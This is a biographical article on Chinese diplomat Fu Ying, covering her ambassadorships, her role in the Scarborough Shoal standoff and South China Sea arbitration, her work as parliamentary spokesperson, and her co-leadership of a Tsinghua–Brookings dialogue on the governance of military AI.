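# Fu Ying: Chinese diplomat, Tsinghua security scholar and voice on AI governance

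## Education, interpreting and three ambassadorships, to 2010

Fu Ying (born January 1953) is a Chinese diplomat who served as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, then as a vice foreign minister, one of several deputies to China's foreign minister. She later founded a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing. From 2013 to 2018 she chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature. She was also the NPC's spokesperson in those years, according to her 2024 Paris Peace Forum speaker biography. She is not a technologist, and appears in debates on artificial intelligence mainly because she led the Chinese side of a track-two dialogue on its military uses with the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Track-two dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former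 officials of different countries, who do not speak for their governments.

### From interpreter to ambassador

Fu grew up in Inner Mongolia and is of Mongolian descent. The Cultural Revolution interrupted her schooling, and for a time she worked at the broadcasting station of a military production unit, travelling between regiments to show propaganda films. She then got a place to study English and French through a recommendation, according to *Savvy envoy has poise under fire*, a South China Morning Post profile published around the time she was promoted to vice minister. She graduated from Beijing Foreign Studies University.

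According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Fu's first post was at the embassy in Romania, where she served from 1978 to 1982 and rose to attaché. She then joined the ministry's Department of Translation and Interpretation. As an interpreter, she worked alongside Chinese leaders including Deng Xiaoping and Jiang Zemin. She left in 1985–86 to study for a master's degree in international relations at the University of Kent in England, which she completed, and then returned to the department until 1990.

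She then moved to the Asian Affairs department and worked on Asia for more than a decade. In 1992 she joined the United Nations Transitional Authority in Cambodia, which managed the country's transition from civil war to an elected government. Tsinghua University describes her as China's first civilian UN peacekeeper there. She returned to the Asian department in 1993, went to the embassy in Indonesia as minister counsellor in 1997, and became ambassador to the Philippines, her first ambassadorship, in 1998.

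### Manila and the grounded ships

The Manila posting was the shortest of the three and came during a tense period in the dispute over reefs in the South China Sea. Time's *Reef Wars* reported that a Philippine reconnaissance flight in November 1998 found China building two concrete, fort-like structures on Mischief Reef, well inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. It is uncertain whether Fu was already in Manila, since official biographies place her there from 1998, while some lists of ambassadors date her arrival to March 1999.

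Fu was certainly ambassador to the Philippines during the dispute over two grounded ships. In 1999 the Philippine navy ran an old ship, the BRP Sierra Madre, aground on Second Thomas Shoal and kept it there as an outpost. The Chinese government asked to tow it away, but Philippine officials refused, saying that their country also claimed the shoal and that repairs to the ship were unfinished, according to the Inquirer's *China wants Ayungin ship gone since ’99*. News of the refusal came out on 2 November 1999, and the next day a second naval ship, the BRP Benguet, ran aground at Scarborough Shoal. Rappler reports that the Philippines removed the Benguet after strong Chinese opposition, but the Sierra Madre stayed. Chinese officials maintain that Manila promised to remove it, which Orlando Mercado, then defence secretary, denies, according to Robles's *‘Never a promise’*.

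It is unclear how much of the Chinese pressure passed through Fu's embassy. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, she recalled the groundings and asked how anyone could stop China from taking more rocks if the Philippines could take new ones. She called the occupation of disputed features a "red line". Enrique Manalo, the Philippine foreign secretary, replied that his country was following international law and that the features she had named were far from the Chinese coast, according to Radio Free Asia's *China warns Philippines of ‘red line’ in the South China Sea* (2025). Her argument also depends on starting in 1999, four years after China seized Mischief Reef, and Robles takes Mercado's comments to mean that the groundings were tit-for-tat.

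Fu returned to Beijing in 2000 as director-general of the Asian department, and relations with the Philippines remained part of her job. In April 2001 the Philippine national security adviser, Roilo Golez, made remarks that the press took as accusing Chinese of smuggling drugs into the country. A few days later Fu invited him to visit China to look at its agriculture. Golez said he would be happy to go and that reporters had misquoted him, according to The Philippine Star's *Ex-ambassador Fu Ying invites Golez to visit China* (2001).

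### The Beijing talks of April 2003

North Korea's nuclear programme was the largest issue she dealt with as head of the department. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea had frozen its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. The agreement broke down in late 2002. American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment programme, which North Korea denied having done. The oil shipments stopped, and in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

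US Secretary of State Colin Powell visited Beijing in February 2003 and asked China to bring the United States and North Korea together. Fu attended the meetings and described them and what followed in her 2017 Brookings paper, *The Korean Nuclear Issue*. North Korea would talk only with the United States, since it saw its weapons as an answer to an American threat, but the Bush administration would not talk with North Korea alone. Chinese envoys carried messages between them until both agreed to three-party talks in Beijing on 23–25 April. Fu led the Chinese delegation. James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, led the American one, and Ri Gun, a deputy director in the North Korean foreign ministry, led the North Korean one.

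By Fu's account, the talks were deadlocked before they opened. At a banquet the day before, Ri walked over to Kelly and told him that North Korea had already reprocessed spent fuel rods, which yields plutonium for bombs. Kelly, visibly upset, told Fu what Ri had said and went to ask Washington for instructions. The next morning the Americans ruled out any separate meeting with the North Koreans, who then refused to attend. China persuaded them to stay in Beijing, but in practice the "three-party talks" were separate talks between China and each of the other two countries.

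Officials described the talks as smoother at the time. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman told reporters that there had been two rounds among the three countries and a small group session, and the White House said that its delegation had put its position directly to the North Koreans. Acronym Institute's *US-DPRK-China Talks, Beijing, April 23/25* collects both statements. Each government had a reason to present the meeting as a success, and Fu had less reason to do so fourteen years later. Arms Control Today's *Chronology* also supports part of her account, reporting that Kelly had strict instructions to avoid bilateral contact. The State Department's public account went further than hers on one point. Its spokesman said that the North Koreans had told the Americans for the first time that they possessed nuclear weapons, according to Kerr's *North Korea, U.S. Meet; Pyongyang Said to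 Claim Nukes* (2003).

The meeting produced no agreement, though the North Koreans offered to give up nuclear and missile work in return for aid and security guarantees. Within months the meeting led to the Six-Party Talks, which added South Korea, Japan and Russia. Wang Yi, then a vice foreign minister, headed the Chinese side when the talks opened in August 2003. Fu's paper describes how the hosts set the tables in a hexagon so that each delegation had its own side. North Korea insisted on private talks with the Americans "under the same roof", but the Americans would not go into a separate room, so the Chinese put sofas, screens and plants in the corners of the hall and reserved one corner for the two delegations.

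Some of the work was still close to interpreting. American officials had told the Chinese that the military option was "on the table". After the Chinese objected, the Americans changed this to "not off the table". Fu passed the new wording to Ri, who asked where the option was, then.

In *A Matter of Respect on Korean Peninsula* (2020), Fu put much of the blame for the failure of the talks on the United States, for refusing to recognise North Korea's security concerns and for hoping to see its government fall. The Bush administration had answered the first charge in 2003, Kerr reports, by saying that the uranium programme began under President Clinton and so could not have been a response to Bush's hostility. Fu's paper gives the Chinese government's case on why the talks failed, and is most useful for its account of the meetings she attended.

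### Canberra and the defection of Chen Yonglin

Fu's next post was Australia, from about 2004 to 2007. On 26 May 2005 Chen Yonglin, the consul for political affairs at the Chinese consulate in Sydney, asked for political asylum at an immigration office. Chen's job had been to carry out policy towards what Chinese officials called the "Five Poisonous Groups": followers of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), democracy activists, and supporters of independence for Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. An immigration official telephoned the consulate to check his identity. Chen said he had begged them not to, but the immigration department said he had not objected. The Senate committee that later investigated could not determine whose account was true, but it thought the call unwise, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Mr Chen Yonglin's request for political asylum*.

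Chen then told the press that China had a thousand spies in Australia and that its agents had kidnapped dissidents there and sent them back to China for punishment. Within days, Fu said publicly that Chen had invented the stories because he did not want to go home at the end of a four-year posting, and that he would face no punishment if he returned (VOA, 2005). She continued to respond publicly for weeks. Los Angeles Times' *Defection Spotlights Chinese Way of Spying* quotes her on Chinese who "want to profit for their own personal agenda". She also joked that when she turned down a dinner with other ambassadors, they told her they understood she was busy with her spy network.

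The Australian government was in an awkward position because it was negotiating a free trade agreement with China. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that Fu warned the government it could encourage more Chinese to seek refuge in Australia. The government still gave Chen a permanent visa in July. Chen then published three consulate documents about Falun Gong adherents to support the claim of a spy network. The Taipei Times noted that Fu had rejected this claim.

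Fu's reply addressed Chen's motives but not the more checkable part of his story. The figure of one thousand agents is hard to prove or disprove. But Chen described collecting information on Falun Gong and the other groups as part of his own daily work at the consulate, and Hao Fengjun, a second Chinese official applying for an Australian visa, made similar charges. On whether Chen could safely return home, the Senate committee found the evidence it heard consistent with his fear of persecution.

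She was perhaps more effective in dealing with the Australian government than in arguing her case in the press. According to the South China Morning Post, she persuaded the foreign minister to sign, for 39 months in a row, certificates restricting Falun Gong's peaceful protests outside her embassy.

A three-hour Australian interview went badly for Fu, and the journalist, whose family had emigrated from eastern Europe, called her a "stubborn communist" in print. Almost two decades later, she wrote in a Communist Party journal that after that interview she began researching interviewers beforehand and trying to take control of the conversation, for instance by answering a loaded question with another question. Zhang summarised her article in *Ex-Chinese ambassador offers rare insight into Beijing’s thinking about foreign media*.

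### London in the Olympic year

Fu arrived in London in April 2007, sixteen months before the Beijing Olympics. In an interview that her Tsinghua centre republished (CISS, *Former Ambassador Fu Ying*, 2022), she said she had focused mainly on the British media there because she found their coverage of China biased and poorly researched.

She took lessons to prepare for it. In her memoir, *Facing Me Is You*, Fu recalls meeting David Hill, who had handled the press for Tony Blair, but his firm was too expensive for the embassy. She hired a smaller company run by an Egyptian-British brother and sister, Sameh and Samah El-Shahat, and paid for it out of the embassy's Olympic funds. They played hostile journalists, filmed her answers and reviewed the footage with her. They told her that her face tightened at hard questions and that viewers would think she had something to hide. They advised her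 to tell stories instead of relying on adjectives and slogans, and to speak more slowly the harsher her words were. She concluded that she should speak to the public behind the journalist instead of quarrelling with the journalist.

In March 2008 protests and riots broke out in Lhasa, the capital of Tibet. Chinese authorities made foreign reporters leave and blocked British news sites. On 18 March Press Gazette's *Rusbridger slams Chinese for censorship of Guardian.co.uk* (2008) reported that Alan Rusbridger, the editor of the Guardian, had written to Fu to call the blocking "deliberate and wholly unacceptable censorship". In her *Letter to the Chairman of the Committee from the Chinese Ambassador* (2008), Fu told the House of Commons foreign affairs committee that protesters had twice tried to attack the embassy and that she had been living in her office for three days. She also listed errors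 in Western coverage. The German broadcaster RTL had apologised for one, and the BBC had corrected a caption that described an ambulance as a heavy military presence.

The Olympic torch reached London on 6 April. Fu was due to carry it, which angered Tibet campaigners. A few days earlier, The Independent's *Chinese ambassador pulls out of torch relay* reported that she had withdrawn, but the embassy denied it. Protesters tried to seize the torch, police made 37 arrests, and organisers changed the route without notice and reordered the runners. Fu jogged with the torch in Chinatown and handed it on undisturbed. BBC News' *Clashes along Olympic torch route* (2008) reported that Chinese state television showed the relay without the protests.

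A week later she published an article in the Sunday Telegraph. It begins with snow falling outside her window on the morning of the relay. After the torch reaches the O2 dome, the article turns to the kind of story her trainers had asked for, about a bus ride to the airport with young women from the Beijing team who had slept about three hours. One of them could not believe that this was the land of Shakespeare and Dickens. In *Chinese Ambassador to UK* (2008), Fu wrote that she had tried to defend London to them and failed.

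She first argued that Western audiences accepted general accusations against China without asking what exactly they meant, and that stories stayed in the news for days without factual support. Some outlets, she wrote, had even used photographs from other countries to prove a crackdown. She added that many of the protesters had probably never seen Tibet. By her figures, the income of farmers and herders there had risen 83.3 per cent in five years, and there was a temple for every 1,600 people, compared with a church for every 3,125 in England.

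In the second part, Fu said that young Chinese who had admired the West were turning against it, and that her own daughter was among those who were puzzled. She warned that "demonization feeds a counter reaction". She answered the complaint that China kept reporters out by saying that the Western media needed to earn respect. But she conceded that British coverage of China had grown a great deal since her student days and that most of it was close to real life there.

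British critics had already made the case against this. Before the relay, Free Tibet's acting director, Anne Holmes, described Fu as the representative of a government that was imposing "a total media blackout in Tibet". The article is weakest on this point, because Fu asked for factual reporting while her government was removing the people who could have gathered the facts. Income figures and temple counts do not show what the police did in Lhasa that March. The errors she had listed to Parliament were real, as some of the broadcasters acknowledged, but they were the kind that a reporter on the spot would be less likely to make.

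In *China in a spin* (2008), Charlie Beckett, who studies journalism at the London School of Economics, called the relay a public relations disaster and wrote that China's leaders were learning, "but not quickly enough". Fu's side also had some British support. Spiked's *Turning China into a whipping boy* (2008) argued that Western activists had made China an object of moral disapproval while knowing little about it. It also reported an observation that Chinese people living in the West, with full access to its press, were angrier than those at home, which makes it harder to attribute Chinese anger to propaganda.

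Fu left London in January 2010 to become a vice foreign minister. Steven Tsang, a China scholar then at Oxford, told the South China Morning Post that she belonged to a group of diplomats whose "language, symbols and ideas" made it hard for outsiders to take critical positions on China. He placed He Yafei, who had just lost his post as vice minister, in another group that was "more brash and aggressive". Tsang thought He Yafei's next job would be a better sign of where Chinese diplomacy was going than Fu's promotion.

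## Vice foreign minister and parliamentary spokesperson, 2010 to 2018

Fu was the second woman to serve as a vice foreign minister and the first since 1979. She was also the first woman from one of China's ethnic minorities to hold the post. Barber (2010), in *Lunch with the FT*, called her "a rare specimen in the ranks of Chinese diplomacy" as she was leaving London.

She first handled relations with Europe. In an interview with the German weekly Die Zeit in the summer of 2010, she brought up human rights before the interviewer did, according to the Japan Times' *The yin and yang of human rights in China* (2010). She recalled that the subject had always been "on the menu" when she was an interpreter three decades earlier, and said China had moved on since. By 2012 she was responsible for Asia, borders and maritime affairs, and ranked fourth in the ministry, according to VERA Files' *PNoy,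 Del Rosario responsible for PH losing control of Scarborough Shoal*. That put her in charge of a dispute with the Philippines, where she had been ambassador.

### The standoff at Scarborough Shoal

Scarborough Shoal is a ring of coral about 220 kilometres west of the Philippine coast. China, the Philippines and Taiwan all claim the shoal, which China calls Huangyan Dao. Fu (2023) explains in *Huangyan Dao* that the main entrance to the lagoon inside the ring is too shallow for vessels of more than 100 tons. Large ships could therefore control the shoal without entering the lagoon. Much of the later argument is about whether China agreed to leave only the lagoon or the whole area.

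The Philippines had de facto control of the shoal in early 2012, and its navy had often detained or expelled Chinese fishermen there, according to AMTI, a maritime project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. On 10 April armed sailors from the navy's largest frigate boarded Chinese fishing boats in the lagoon. The crews called for help, and two unarmed Chinese surveillance ships took up position at the entrance. Two days later the Philippines replaced the frigate with a coast guard ship. The fishing boats then left, but talks broke down because the Philippines did not want the fishermen to keep their catch and neither government would withdraw its last ship first.

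Photographs of fishermen standing stripped to the waist on deck caused outrage in China. Fu writes that she coordinated the response with other Chinese agencies and that the Philippine government refused any talks. Her claim about the refusal is not quite right for the first days, since AMTI reports "promising" talks on 13 April between Philippine foreign secretary Albert del Rosario and the Chinese ambassador in Manila.

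On 7 May Fu summoned Alex Chua, the Philippine chargé d'affaires in Beijing, for the third time in a month. In her press release, she accused Manila of "serious mistakes" and said China was ready for any escalation, according to Radio Free Asia's *Beijing Ready for 'Escalation' of Dispute*. In her later account of the meeting, she said she had told Chua that the Chinese fishing boats would return to the lagoon and had called for restraint.

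By 21 May, five Chinese government ships and more than a dozen fishing boats faced two Philippine vessels. Chinese ports had also been rejecting Philippine fruit. Many people saw this as economic pressure, though AMTI notes that China had begun tightening its quarantine rules in March, before the standoff, and that Manila never officially accused Beijing of coercion. President Benigno Aquino then authorised Senator Antonio Trillanes to negotiate through a back channel. Between May and July, Trillanes met Fu and another Chinese official about 16 times.

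### What Fu and Campbell agreed

Kurt Campbell, the US assistant secretary of state for East Asia, was also trying to end the standoff. Fu met him in Phnom Penh on 24 May and again on 1 June at a hotel in Virginia, near a forum she was attending. Aquino was due in Washington on 8 June, and the American government did not want the standoff to dominate the visit.

By Fu's account, Campbell complained at length in Virginia about Chinese fishermen who had strung ropes across the lagoon entrance. She asked him what part the United States had played in starting the incident, and he said none. She told him that the Philippine boats had to leave the lagoon and that China would keep its guard over the shoal. Campbell agreed that the Philippine boats had to leave and hoped China would pull its boats out too. Fu replied that she had no authority to promise anything, but she thought the Chinese government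 boats would have no need to stay in the lagoon if the Philippine boats left. On 3 June Campbell telephoned to say the Philippine boats had gone. Fu writes that Beijing then ordered its own boats out, and cites a Philippine statement of 5 June confirming that both governments' boats had left the lagoon.

In this version, China broke no promise because it had discussed only the lagoon. American officials, however, believed they had an agreement for both China and the Philippines to withdraw, according to a 2014 Financial Times report quoted by the blog China Matters (2016). Harry Thomas, the US ambassador in Manila, told del Rosario that Beijing had accepted a simultaneous withdrawal, a Philippine official told the journalist Ellen Tordesillas. The last two Philippine vessels left the shoal on 15 June, but the Chinese ships stayed. Manila first said that its vessels had left to avoid a typhoon,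 then protested that China should have left as well. On 18 June a Chinese spokesman wondered where the "so-called commitment" had come from, Rappler reported.

Philippine leaders have repeated the charge ever since. Aquino accused Beijing in 2016 of reneging on a deal brokered by the United States, according to the Philippine Star's *Aquino* (2016). Del Rosario said in 2021 that all ships were supposed to leave by a certain hour and that China had "deceitfully breached" the agreement, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Former DFA chief claims China 'deceitfully breached' a US-brokered agreement* (2021). But Teodoro Locsin, then foreign secretary, replied that the Americans had only used their "good offices" to help the two governments communicate, the Manila Bulletin reported in *US-brokered 'deal' to end 2012 Scarborough Shoal standoff* (2021).

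VERA Files' *The back channels* gives a version between the two. Its Chinese sources said Fu had offered to relay Campbell's suggestion to Beijing, which was willing to pull out gradually but never committed to leaving completely. Trillanes had been working on a similar staged withdrawal, in which China would quietly remove two ships a day. Del Rosario then ordered the Philippine vessels out in the middle of the night, relying on what Thomas had told him, and Aquino was displeased. AMTI says Manila's publicity may have wrecked whatever arrangement existed, because Chinese officials did not want to look weak at home.

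The middle version seems the most likely. Fu's remark about the lagoon was conditional, but a tired American negotiator with a presidential visit a week away could easily have taken it as a yes, and by the time it reached Manila it would have been understood as an agreement. Del Rosario's words from the period also fit her account better than his later ones do. In the Inquirer's *China has yet to fulfil commitment to remove vessels from Scarborough Shoal*, he was waiting for China to remove vessels "from that lagoon", a much smaller demand than a full withdrawal. His words also suggest that some Chinese vessels, perhaps fishing boats, were slower to leave than Fu implies.

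Still, Fu was an interested party writing years later, and her claim that Campbell simply fell for del Rosario's "spin" is harder to accept. By her own account, Campbell later told her, "You've successfully manipulated us." The Philippines lost the shoal, whatever she said in Virginia, and by July there were reports of Chinese ships chasing Filipino fishermen away.

### From Manila to the tribunal

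Fu went to Manila in October 2012 to persuade the Philippine government to keep the two countries' dispute bilateral, without involving the United States or an international court. These were the first formal talks there since the Scarborough standoff. She brought Aquino a message of friendship from President Hu Jintao, and the two sides reaffirmed plans to double trade to $60 billion by 2016, according to the Inquirer's *China seeks better ties with Manila, says envoy* (2012). Neither side mentioned Scarborough in public. Del Rosario told reporters that they had decided to set contentious issues aside and "agreed to disagree", Rappler reported.

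The visit changed little. On 22 January 2013 the Philippines began arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets out countries' rights at sea. Fu suspects that del Rosario had been preparing the case while negotiations were still going on. Del Rosario had said so openly. According to AMTI, Manila announced on 17 April 2012, a week into the standoff, that it would seek arbitration, but the government settled on the idea only after failing to win the support of its South-East Asian neighbours in July.

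In May 2016, with a ruling close, Fu and Wu Shicun, the head of a Chinese research institute on the South China Sea, published a reply of more than 9,000 words. The reply, *South China Sea: How We Got to This Stage* (2016), appeared in the American magazine the National Interest and in China Newsweek within the same week, according to Wong's *Former Chinese diplomat blames US meddling as key to growing tensions*.

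Most of the article recounts the history of the dispute. Fu and Wu argue that nobody disputed China's ownership of the Spratly Islands, the largest island group in the dispute, before the 1930s, and that the United States raised no objection when China published a map of its claims in 1947. Other countries began to occupy islands in earnest after surveys found oil there. Relations remained manageable until 2009, when a UN deadline for seabed claims prompted competing submissions and the Obama administration turned its attention to Asia. By their figures, American reconnaissance flights near the islands rose from about 260 in 2009 to more than 1,200 in 2014.

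Fu and Wu's historical case depends heavily on American silence. They treat that silence, along with American requests for Taiwan's permission to survey some of the reefs, as recognition of China's claim. But they also describe the 1951 peace treaty, in which Japan gave up the islands without any statement of who would get them, and they call American policy at the time "pragmatic". That sounds more like a government avoiding the question. Their account of recent years is more persuasive where it explains how each country's moves looked from Beijing, and they concede that no single event caused the escalation. They are also candid about Scarborough, writing that after June 2012 China stationed ships there for the long term, "putting the Island under its control".

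They reject the arbitration for two main reasons. The first is that the case was really about sovereignty and maritime boundaries. The convention does not cover sovereignty over land, and in 2006 China had opted out of compulsory arbitration of boundary disputes under Article 298. The second is that Manila had refused serious dialogue since the Scarborough incident and so could not say that negotiations had failed.

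The second reason is hard to reconcile with Fu's own diplomacy. She had met Aquino's envoys repeatedly in 2012, in talks she later called calm and rational, and had gone to Manila herself that October. The first is a more serious legal objection, and its strength depends on what the Philippines asked the tribunal. Carnegie Endowment (2016) points out that Manila asked what kind of features these were and what rights followed from that, not who owned them. Those questions can be answered without knowing the owner, though the answers affect how much an owner's claim is worth. The convention also gives the tribunal the power to settle disputes about its own jurisdiction. In October 2015 it accepted jurisdiction over seven of the fifteen Philippine submissions and put off a decision on the rest.

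The final award, on 12 July 2016, went largely in the Philippines' favour. Among other things, the tribunal found that China had unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal. China's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2016) declared the award "null and void". Fu and Wu had been right that the convention contained no means of enforcing a decision against China. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard protested about a floating barrier that its Chinese counterpart had installed at the shoal.

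### Hong Kong, August 2016

Rodrigo Duterte had become president of the Philippines less than two weeks before the award, and he wanted better relations with China. He sent Fidel Ramos, an 88-year-old former president, to "break the ice". In the Maritime Review's *Ice-Breaking During Global Warming*, Ramos recalls that he reached Fu through a golfing partner, a Hong Kong businessman who knew her. Few other contacts were available because August is holiday season in China. Fu broke off a family holiday in the Mongolian desert to meet Ramos and brought Wu Shicun.

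They met on 10 and 11 August in a house on Victoria Peak and signed a joint statement, which repeated that everyone was there in a private capacity. The statement listed possible areas of cooperation, such as fishing, tourism and action against drug smuggling, and said that China would welcome Ramos in Beijing. DW's *Manila, Beijing hold informal talks* (2016) noted that it did not directly address the most contentious disputes.

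Fu and Ramos were only partly acting in a private capacity, since Ramos was Duterte's envoy and Fu chaired a parliamentary committee. The private capacity was still useful because it let them leave out the award, which the two governments would have had to address in formal talks. Duterte made a state visit to Beijing that October. He had already wanted to improve relations before the Hong Kong meeting, so it is hard to say how much the meeting contributed.

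### Speaking for the NPC

Fu left the foreign ministry in March 2013 to chair the NPC's foreign affairs committee, which examines treaties and bills on foreign relations and handles exchanges with other parliaments. She also became the NPC's first female spokesperson. The spokesperson's most visible duty is a televised press conference just before the annual session opens in early March. Chinese and foreign reporters can ask about the session's agenda, foreign policy and the armed forces. Fu gave five of these press conferences, from 2013 to 2017. According to its publisher, Fu's memoir describes her preparations in detail, from what to wear to how to answer questions about North Korea's nuclear programme.

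The defence budget came up regularly at Fu's press conferences. At her last, on 4 March 2017, she said that it would grow by about 7 per cent that year and that defence spending was around 1.3 per cent of China's economic output. She then asked which of the past decade's wars, with their dead and refugees, China had caused.

Fu later recommended this technique, answering with a question, in her Communist Party journal article. Her question works well on television because the obvious answer is "none". But it also changes the subject from what China might do with a stronger military to whether it had recently started a war, which leaves out actions short of war, such as taking control of Scarborough Shoal.

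As vice minister, Fu had prepared for foreign interviewers in much the same way. Before an interview with Germany's Der Spiegel in 2011, she had her staff prepare her for questions on human rights, the Chinese military and political reform. She had come to assume that Western reporters would start from a negative view of China, and decided to deflect questions she considered hostile. According to Zhang, she wrote that she had at times felt wronged by foreign media. This approach risks deflecting fair questions about real problems too.

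She could also answer with evidence. In 1999, during a fishing dispute near Scarborough Shoal, she stopped at a newsstand on her way to speak to journalists in Manila and bought a map made by the Philippine government's mapping agency. She went through it with the reporters. The map could not settle who owned the shoal, but it gave them something they could check, and by her account they all agreed that it showed the shoal outside Philippine territory.

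In March 2018 Zhang Yesui, another former vice foreign minister, succeeded her as committee chair and spokesperson. Fu became a vice-chair of the committee in the 13th NPC while also working at Tsinghua University. Some biographies say she was vice-chair until 2019, but the Manila Bulletin's *China asserts rejection of arbitral ruling on SCS dispute* still gave her that title when reporting on a later forum on relations with the Philippines, where she said that China could not accept the arbitration "because it's not fair".

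## The Tsinghua centre and the talks with Brookings on military AI

Tsinghua University established the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) on 7 November 2018, eight months after Fu stopped chairing the NPC's foreign affairs committee. Her biographies give either 2018 or 2019 as the year she became the centre's chair, but she held the post by July 2019. CISS studies international security and writes policy advice, and says it serves "China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance among those that commission the centre's research.

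Fu no longer runs the centre. On Think Tanks, a directory of research institutes, listed her as the centre's leader in 2021 and Da Wei, a Tsinghua professor of international relations, in 2023. Da is still the director. China-US Focus, which publishes Fu's articles, calls her "Founding Chair", and CISS's staff lists do not include her.

### How the dialogue began

CISS took up AI in 2019. That July it held a session on the subject at the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua hosts. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, gave this account in Brookings' public discussion *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the talks, traced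 them to an earlier conversation he had had with "a very senior leader", whom he did not name.

Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, said talk of an AI arms race was common at the time. The computer program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and the American and Chinese governments had little contact about what such systems might do in war. He and his colleagues thought rules on nuclear weapons had started between two rivals and then spread, and they hoped rules on AI might do the same.

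Fu came to the subject through relations between the great powers. In 2019 she published an article in a Chinese journal on how AI would affect international relations. At a forum with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt that November, she said that China and the United States led the field and so had a greater responsibility to think about what to do. She said the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted some restraints only after crises that threatened to destroy humanity, and asked whether it would take a bigger crisis this time. The text of her remarks was published in 2020 as *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*.

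### Three rounds in private

Fu and John Allen, then president of Brookings, led the first three rounds, each a day long. The teams met in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and in Munich on 14 February 2020. They held the third round online on 31 October 2020 because of the pandemic. The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, an American research institute, funded the talks.

The talks were unofficial, but several participants had ties to the armed forces. Allen was a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan. *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (Huang, 2020) lists two engineers from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of military electronics, on the Chinese team. By the fifth round, in October 2021, the Chinese project lead was Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, a military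 university, according to CISS.

Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos. Meserole thought the most useful were those on how AI systems fail. If American officials believe that the Chinese do not understand these failures and will deploy unsafe weapons, they have a reason to cut corners on safety themselves, and the same is true in reverse. A memo that shows an understanding of the failures weakens that reason.

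Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, describe four topics:

- **Off-limits targets:** whether AI-enabled weapons, in which AI helps to find, choose or attack targets or advises those who do, need new limits on what they may attack, or "AI-free zones" where nobody may use them.
- **Proportionality and human oversight:** how to keep such weapons from escalating a conflict by accident.
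- **Off-limits data:** what data armed forces may use to train the systems, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data. Corrupted data could lead a system to take a civilian target for a military one.
- **Norm-building:** what part China and the United States should play in setting international rules.

### Fu's case for regulating AI weapons

Fu and Allen made the talks public on 17 December 2020 with an essay each in Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. Fu began by discussing the proposal to ban weapons that find and kill people on their own. She thought that worldwide consensus on a total ban would be hard to reach and that negotiations would take a long time. Meanwhile, at the current pace of development, "militarization is all but inevitable". She wrote that requiring AI-enabled weapons to comply with existing international law would be more practical.

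This argument is about feasibility, and Fu mentions but does not answer the moral objection that no machine should have power over human life. Slow negotiations are a reason to adopt other rules in the meantime, but they do not by themselves show that a ban is the wrong goal. The next day, Fu told a forum at Tsinghua that experts considered the militarisation of AI inevitable, and called for an "inclusive international governance committee" to work out norms, the South China Morning Post reported. Whether it was inevitable depended a good deal on the two countries in the talks, China and the United States.

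The first of three technical dangers Fu named was that AI's inherent defects may make it hard for an attacker to limit a strike. She doubted whether existing systems could reliably tell military targets from civilian ones or avoid excessive harm to civilians. An army cannot lawfully use a weapon with those defects in a crowded city. Existing law, her alternative to a ban, would therefore rule out many uses that supporters of a ban want to stop if it were strictly applied, but each government would be judging its own weapons.

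The next danger was bad data. Biases in training data can lead a system to give commanders wrong recommendations, and another country could deliberately contaminate the data so that false reconnaissance prompts a real deployment. She proposed rules for how armed forces collect, label and monitor their data, including a minimum quantity.

Fu called the last danger, cooperation between people and machines, the "ultimate challenge". She argued that AI does not reproduce human intuition, emotion or responsibility, and that people often cannot tell how it reached a result. In battle, these limits could turn a mistake into an international crisis. She wrote that countries should prohibit decision-support systems "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this would prohibit all such systems, since she held that no machine has a sense of responsibility.

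The essay ends with a call for official talks and a list of Chinese statements in favour of cooperation, including a speech by Xi Jinping and a 2018 white paper on AI standards. It does not cover the Chinese military's plans for AI, which are discussed more openly in the centre's later work. In the 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that Xi has repeatedly stressed the need to speed up the military's "intelligentization".

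### Five levels of autonomy

The Chinese team also proposed grading weapons by how autonomous they are. Fu suggested five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The names resemble those engineers use for self-driving cars. She did not define the levels, but hoped that clear ones would make it easier to specify the human role at each.

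Suppose an army sends an armed drone with several modes to look for a mobile missile launcher. In manual mode, an operator steers it and the software only outlines vehicles that look like launchers. In veto mode, the drone chooses a target and attacks unless the operator cancels within ten seconds. With the radio link off, it attacks whatever it identifies as a launcher. Manual mode would presumably be near the bottom of Fu's scale, veto mode at "highly automated" and the mode without a radio link at "fully automated".

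A shared scale of automation would let the two governments use the same terms to mean the same things. They could agree, for instance, never to use fully automated weapons near cities, and each could decide which rank of officer must approve each level. An American officer told that a Chinese drone was "highly automated" would know that someone could still call off the attack.

If one operator supervises twenty drones and five choose targets at the same moment, the operator has two seconds for each. The drones would still count as "highly automated", but the operator's veto would be worth very little. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, writes in a later paper from the dialogue, Sisson, Kahl and colleagues' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, that in many systems nominally under human control, the person only gives formal approval. The level of automation also does not show whether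 an attack is lawful. If a bus is parked beside the launcher, someone still has to weigh the passengers' lives against the military gain, whichever mode the drone is in.

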